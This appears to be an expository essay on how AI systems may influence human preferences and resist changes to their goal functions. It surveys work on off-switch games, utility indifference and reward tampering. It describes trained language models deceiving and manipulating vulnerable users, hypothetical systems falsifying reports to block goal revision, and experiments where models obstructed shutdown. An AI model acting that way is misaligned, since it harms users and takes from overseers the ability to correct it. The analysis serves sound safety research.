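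The reason is that the system loses points only once, when it changes her preferences, but gains points at every later step. If the change loses 1,000 points and then brings one extra point a day, the system makes up the loss after about 1,000 days. A system that planned only a month ahead would not change her preferences.

Shorter horizons therefore prevent some influence, including any that would take longer than the system plans ahead. But they also leave out delayed harms. A clickbait headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. With a longer horizon, however, a recommender might learn how to make its users addicted.

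Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which inaction earns one point per step. Influence loses ten points at each of the first two steps, then earns nine at the third and one point less at each step after that. Influence is the better plan for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse one for all others. A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to prevent influence would therefore create an incentive for it.

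It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A video site might choose each recommendation to maximise how long the user keeps watching in that session. The software chooses one recommendation at a time, but the watching time also depends on the recommendations that follow. Carroll and colleagues report that some practitioners expect repeated deployment and retraining to eventually make such a system behave the same way as one that plans far ahead.

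### What influence means for a revisable goal function

Carroll and colleagues think their model could easily be adapted to a society whose combined preferences change. If people revise a machine's goal function, it then matters a great deal whether the machine takes future revisions into account when it plans.

Suppose a town's automated buses score 0.4 for safety and 0.9 for speed, and the goal function gives each a weight of 0.5, for a total of 0.65. The system could use the screens on the buses to show the minutes saved on each trip and never mention a near miss. This would take effort away from driving and lower the first year's score to 0.55. But residents would care more about speed by the next revision, which would change the weights to 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for speed. The driving that originally scored 0.65 would then score 0.80.

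| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 under the new function | Year 2 under the present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screens | 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Screens that promote speed | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

A system that maximises its score under whichever function is in force promotes speed, because that scores 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35, while ordinary screens score 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30. A system that scores both years by the present function uses ordinary screens, because they still score 1.30 and promoting speed scores only 0.55 + 0.65 = 1.20. Promoting speed does not make the buses drive any better, and its higher score in the first system comes entirely from the residents' change of mind. Designers should therefore build the second kind of system, although this raises the separate question of whether a machine that judges outcomes only by its present function would let people replace that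 function.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a system that always plans as if the person's current preferences will last, and replans whenever they change. This is close to regular revision. The system leaves the original Bob alone. It pushes Derek into poetry because he wants that at first, but stops encouraging him once he dislikes the life. Replanning spares Derek the endless misery that sticking to his initial preferences would have caused, but it doesn't prevent the bad start.

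Updating the goal function doesn't help Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist, because when the system asks him again, he asks for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues therefore warn that even regular retraining may not undo lock-in. If the buses have made residents care less about safety, the next survey will record their new preference, and the next goal function will reinforce it. Measuring satisfaction would not reveal the problem either.

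A town could look for such influence by also surveying similar people in a district that doesn't have the buses yet. The comparison becomes less reliable the more the two groups talk to each other, and impossible once every district has the buses.

The town could also create an influence incentive through how it chooses its software. Suppose that every four years it renews the contract of whichever supplier's buses had the most satisfied passengers. Even if no program plans beyond the current trip, the town will tend to keep one that happens to make passengers easier to please and replace the others.

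### Experiments with user feedback

The examples so far show what would be best by a given objective, but a real system may never discover it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with existing safety training, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with users played by other language models, which rated its answers, and the researchers trained it on those ratings. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

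The conversations began from 128,000 different situations in four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of answers that supported them. In the second, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. In the third, users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

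The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in every setting. It encouraged drug use, violence and theft. It claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of the trip. It left out the dangers of harmful actions, which led far more users to go ahead with them. It also agreed with even extreme political views.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. An inspector who read a hundred conversations would come across about two bad ones.

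Common safeguards helped only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though the model did better on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

These results are stronger evidence that models learn to exploit people's weaknesses than that they learn to change people's preferences. The model gave only one answer in the therapy and political conversations and two in the others, which left little time to change what anyone wanted. The users who were unsure about a harmful action are most like Bob, because the model's advice affected what they did and therefore how they rated it later. But the researchers arranged for those who went ahead to have a good experience, which they acknowledge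 was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would reward harmful answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a milder case, in which researchers trained chatbots to earn "love" reactions. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2 per cent with moderate training and 2.8 per cent with aggressive training. The trained chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions. They had learned to end conversations because people tend to send "love" reactions at the end, and there is no sign that users had come to enjoy goodbyes more.

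Other experiments show that language models can change people's minds when researchers set them up to do so. Tomašev and colleagues cite one in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy. In another, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the other person. None of these experiments tests whether a system that learns from real users over months would learn to influence them without being set up to do so.

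### Influence that people may welcome

A ban on all influence would also rule out much that people want from AI. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Students expect a teacher to change what interests them, and patients often go to therapy because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. The difficulty is deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate.

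Diana's case shows why a formula is unlikely to settle this. She is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions change her preferences in the same way they change his. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, yet any rule that depends only on the numbers must treat them alike. A system following ParetoUD leaves both alone, while one following the real-time objective converts Bob and gets Diana to exercise.

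Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They treat alignment as the task of regulating it, and distinguish four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and her general values. A system should try to improve people's well-being, but only within limits on how it changes them. They propose five:

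- *Inner coherence*: it should not create lasting conflict between the layers, for example by helping someone earn more for her family through work that keeps her away from them.
- *Reflective endorsement*: she should not regret the outcome when she looks back.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate.
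- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: when it is unclear what she wants, the system should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion. Epistemic integrity is more useful here. It forbids the system from showing Bob the theories if they are false, but allows the trainer to nudge Diana as long as the trainer doesn't mislead her. It can distinguish the two cases because it uses information about Bob's and Diana's beliefs that the ratings leave out. Kanwal and Tran restrict it to factual errors, so it can't settle moral disagreements.

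Bounded influence is the easiest of the limits to express as a number. Kanwal and Tran compare the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = distance between the expected θₜ under π and the expected θₜ under π₀

The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum δ. This maximum limits the distance from the baseline, although it is described as a limit on the speed of change. Suppose a resident would give speed a weight of 40 per cent without the buses, and δ is 5 points. The buses could raise her weight to 45 per cent in a single month without exceeding δ, but if they raised it by one point a month, they would exceed δ in the sixth month.

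The formula can also miss large changes because it uses expected preferences. If a policy is equally likely to move her weight to 20 or to 60, the expected weight is still 40 and Δ is zero. Similarly, if someone applied the formula to a town's average resident, the buses could divide the town into two hostile camps without using any of the budget. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging would correct this.

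Choosing the baseline also requires judgement. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor rather than with no teaching at all. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is a poor standard when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because intervention may then be needed to protect their agency. They present no experiment and don't specify how large the limits should be or how to measure conflict between layers, so regulators would have to decide these things before they could apply the proposal.

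One of their distinctions is useful even without those numbers. They separate the actions a system chooses from the *interaction structure*, the way it presents information and options, which they leave to designers and institutions. For the buses, the town could let the system choose routes but keep control of what the screens show. It could also occasionally ask passengers to estimate the number of near misses last year. If their guesses became less accurate, the screens would be misleading them, even if every figure shown was true.

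The town should set such limits before the buses go into service. If it waits, the buses may already have influenced the people who set them.

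## Whether an agent will let its goal function be changed

A bus system that judges every plan by its present goal function may have a reason to oppose the next revision, even though it has no reason to promote speed on its screens. Suppose the council intends to give safety more weight, and the system can predict how its buses will drive afterwards. By the present function, the next few years score 10 if the function stays as it is and 2 if the buses switch to the new one. Preventing the change, for instance by leaving near misses out of the system's report to the council, would lower the score by 1. Prevention therefore scores 10 − 1 = 9 and acceptance scores 2, so a system that maximises its present function prevents the change. It would do so even without a survival instinct, because the present function gives a low score to the results of the new one.

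Prevention can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. If it succeeds with probability p and the change goes ahead otherwise, it is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) − 1 = 8p + 1, which is more than the 2 from allowing the change whenever p is above one in eight. A small revision creates a weaker incentive. If the new function led to results worth 9.5 by the old one, even successful prevention would be worse, at 10 − 1 = 9. Frequent small revisions might therefore meet less resistance than rare large ones, unless the system plans far enough ahead to add up their effects.

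*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrated this with an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it used to value, so it has good reason to guard its original goal. Omohundro allowed three exceptions: when the function rewards its own alteration, when it is so large that deleting unused parts saves valuable storage, and when openly adopting a goal of revenge deters enemies.

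This tendency is usually called *goal-content integrity*. It is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

The argument applies only to machines that can consider their own goal function when they plan and can affect it. The planner in the automated lorry only compares routes, so deceiving the legislature is not among its options. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) likewise considers it straightforward to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. The difficulty begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who might press it.

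### What a ban on self-modification leaves open

An agent that maximises its present goal function would usually obey the ban on self-modification set by Elands and colleagues, because changing the function would be equally bad by that function's standard whoever did it. But people also have to be able to update the function, and the agent has the same reason to resist their changes. The ban includes no way to enforce it, and it doesn't cover an agent that leaves its function alone but obstructs the people who want to revise it.

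Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. It must at least tolerate being altered or switched off, and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure people can still correct any new systems it builds.

The town could try to get this behaviour with a penalty, such as 20 points for falsifying a report. Falsification would then lose the system more points than it gained. But the system would still gain 8 points from keeping its function, so it would have a reason to look for a method the penalty doesn't cover. For example, it might run its riskiest trips on days when no inspector is on board. Soares and colleagues argue that a system that searches for such methods is already badly designed, even if its designers expect the search to fail. They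 compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Technical barriers have a similar weakness. Blockchain might keep outsiders away from the goal function, but the agent itself may be harder to keep out. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. They and others have therefore looked for designs in which the agent gains nothing by interfering.

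### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) describes an AI guarded with explosives by people who plan to destroy it at the first sign of defection. A very capable AI could respond by taking control of the explosives or of the person with the detonator. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off. An article also titled *Utility indifference*, in the online reference work Arbital, defines the method for any switch that moves an AI from one utility function to another, so it can also apply to a change of goals.

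In the bus example, the town would credit the system with 8 points for accepting the revision. Accepting would then be worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as keeping the old function, while preventing the revision would be worth 9 because prevention uses up 1 point. With a credit of 5, accepting would be worth only 7, and the system would still do better by preventing the revision. With a credit of 12, accepting would be worth 14, and the system would have a reason to provoke a revision, perhaps by driving so badly that residents demanded one.

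A fixed credit also goes out of date. If a new road made the old function easier to satisfy, keeping it might be worth 15, and the system would resist again. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a version that calculates the credit separately for each action a the agent might take beforehand:

credit(a) = expected old score if no revision follows a − expected new score if a revision follows a

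The second score comes from the new function because the agent will be pursuing it by then. If the buses' expected score under the new function were 6, the credit would be 4 and the total would again be 10. Whatever the agent does, its expected total is the same with a revision as without one.

This removes the reason to block the revision, but also any reason to keep the means of revision working. Suppose the radio link that delivers new weights to the buses needs a repair that would lower the score under the old function by 0.1. Without the repair, many buses will miss the update, and the expected score under the new function will fall from 6 to 1.

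| | No revision | Revision: new score + credit |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the link | 9.9 | 6 + 3.9 = 9.9 |
| Leave it broken | 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |

The system leaves the link broken because the credit makes up for all the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that it will do this however little it saves and however large the damage. Likewise, an agent that writes software for new machines would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them obey a later correction.

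The formula can also reward an agent for causing its own correction. In their example, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The credit raises the utility with a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A bus system built on this principle could gain by arranging for its goal function to be revised after every bad winter.

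Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They think the neglect of the link is harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

### Making the agent uncertain

An agent might accept correction more readily if it treated correction as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off, which has a utility of 0.

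Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts immediately, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and she judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone. In general, the gain from waiting is:

gain = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

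U is the action's value to her, π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of that value, and E means the expected value. If she always judges correctly, the gain is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. A positive gain requires her choice to depend on U. A lightning strike that switched the robot off at random would give the robot no information about U.

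The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the person makes more mistakes:

| Probability that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait, no mistakes | Wait, wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

In the last row, the robot does better by bypassing a person who is wrong one time in ten. With these payoffs, it waits only if the person's error rate is below its own estimate of the probability that the action is bad. Bypassing a person is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a wrongly confident machine would also bypass a competent council.

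Later work relaxes some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not always enough, as the last row of the table shows.

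Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. But if a machine with an explicit goal function takes the legislature's weights as the definition of what is good, it has no doubt about its objective for a later correction to resolve. To leave room for doubt, it would have to treat the weights as evidence of what people want, which would give the legislature less control over how it behaves.

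A deeper objection is the problem of *fully updated deference*. An agent that defers only in order to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If the robot could find out from other data whether the action is good, it would act only in the good cases, for an expected utility of 6. Waiting for a person who is wrong 10 per cent of the time has an expected utility of 5. The robot would therefore disable the switch, study the data and decide for itself.

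This is a problem because the robot can learn the wrong answer, since its uncertainty covers only the possibilities its designers thought of. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. It would readily learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist if its programmers tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Their protest might change its estimate of what satisfies people without making it doubt that satisfaction is the goal.

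Changing preferences weaken the objection somewhat. If residents' views keep drifting, the system can never finish learning them, just as the error in the town's Kalman filter never falls to zero when q is positive. The system therefore always has some reason to consult people. But that reason is only as strong as the system's remaining uncertainty, and it disappears if the system can predict the drift better than residents can report it.

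### Agents that can steer what they learn

An agent that learns its goal while acting on it may be able to choose what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is easy and brings a reward of 10, while success as a doctor is hard and brings 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother is still the better plan if it carries a penalty of 1 under both goals, because it leaves a reward of 9 rather than 1.

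Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the expected result of its learning. In an *unriggable* process they can't, but the agent may still benefit from interfering. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and gives it the goal of winning for that side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will have to make its opponent win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

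A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world that its actions can't alter. For example, an agent might have to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If the reward is instead whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write it itself. The designers can prevent this by specifying the reward that someone *would have* written if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but gains nothing by doing so.

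Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small simulated grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a penalty of 0.1 for every move. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learning agent never asked them. Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it valued taking the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It scored −0.1 by the correct goal. An agent with the hypothetical kind of goal went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

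Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for a revisable goal function, which people are supposed to modify throughout its life. The town could tell its buses to follow the function that residents would have written if the buses had never entered service. The buses would then gain nothing by influencing residents, but revision would lose most of its point, since residents revise the function because of what they learn from living with the buses.

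A better reference would be a year of ordinary driving with no promotional messages. This would include residents' experience of the buses but exclude any attempt to persuade them. The system would have to predict what residents would have wanted after such a year, and the town would need a way to check the prediction.

### Designs that remove the reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues compare several agents in another simulated grid. The user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that change how much the function rewards rocks and diamonds.

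| Agent | What it does about the function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes it to reward both | Rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by its present function and foresees changes | Avoids the user | Rocks |
| Judges by its present function and ignores future changes | Neither avoids the user nor tampers | Diamonds |
| Tries to learn what the user intends | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

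The agent in the first row would break the ban on self-modification. The agent in the second row, like the bus system at the start of this section, would obey the ban and block the user's correction.

The agent in the third row always plans as if it will keep pursuing its present function, even if someone is about to replace it. In the bus example, it would value the coming years at 10 whether or not the council revised the function, so preventing the revision would only lower that value by 1, to 9. The agent's forecast is wrong by design, and the error makes it accept the revision. After the revision, it plans in the same way with the new function.

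Such an agent may waste effort, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out. It also has no reason to protect its function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice of design depends on whether it matters more that the agent guards the function or that it lets people change it. For the buses, the town could choose the agent that accepts changes and make its own engineers responsible for security.

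The guarantee for this agent requires the function to be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A published goal function may not be private. If pedestrians read that the buses give safety little weight, they may keep off the road, and the buses could then go faster. So a system could gain from a revision that frightened pedestrians, even if it ignored how the revision would change its own driving. Designers would have to check for such effects before publishing a function.

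The agent in the last row has a reason to seek correction, but it may do so by undesirable means, such as interrogating the user. It may also ignore a revision it judges uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two designs, so that the agent learns what people intend but plans as if its learning method will never change. It then has no reason to stop people from replacing a learning method that starts to cause problems.

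Everitt and colleagues assume a single intended task that stays the same, so every update corrects a mistake. Under the goal-function proposal, an update may also reflect a change in people's preferences. An agent that assumed a fixed target would treat an old vote and a new one as evidence about the same preference, and might compromise between them. To follow the new vote, it would need a model of how preferences change.

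An agent can also leave its goal function alone and falsify the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, exploits the fault to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. A possible remedy is to base the reward on the car's best estimate of its location. If the car recognizes that the GPS reading is false, that estimate will show that it hasn't arrived. This works only if the reward function interprets the estimate correctly. Everitt and colleagues leave it to future work to turn their designs into practical algorithms and test them.

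### An AI that revises its own goals

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig rejects the assumption that a highly intelligent machine would keep the goal it started with. He considers an agent fully autonomous only if it can change its goals, and he thinks it would do so using its values, higher-order standards for interpreting and choosing goals. Even a simple goal such as making paper clips needs interpretation, and an agent that understood what paper clips are for might see no point in filling the world with them. Totschnig concludes that people can't make a superintelligent machine safe by choosing the right goal for it, because it could later drop that goal.

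In her commentary on his article, Louise Dennis accepts part of this. The standard argument that an agent will never choose to change its utility function assumes that the agent predicts the results of its actions perfectly and always picks the best action. A real system has an imperfect model of the world and limited time, so it could change its function by accident, or on purpose if it used a method of reasoning other than pure maximisation.

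But Dennis doubts that autonomy requires a changeable final goal. An AI could have serving humanity as its highest goal and take up or drop lesser goals, such as making paper clips, as circumstances change. Most people would probably call it autonomous, although its highest goal never changes. She also questions whether a machine has to discover its values for itself. If people could specify the values accurately and make them unchangeable, the machine might revise its goals freely and still be safe.

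Her reply doesn't fully defend the ban on self-modification. Permanent values would limit how the machine could change its goals, but a society whose own values change would need to revise the permanent values too. The machine might resist that revision, just as it might resist a change to its goals.

In recent experiments using artificial test scenarios, some language models obstructed a shutdown or acted strategically to avoid retraining, while others accepted the change. Their behaviour often depended on how the researchers worded the instructions, so the tests show that resistance can occur but not how common it would be in ordinary use.
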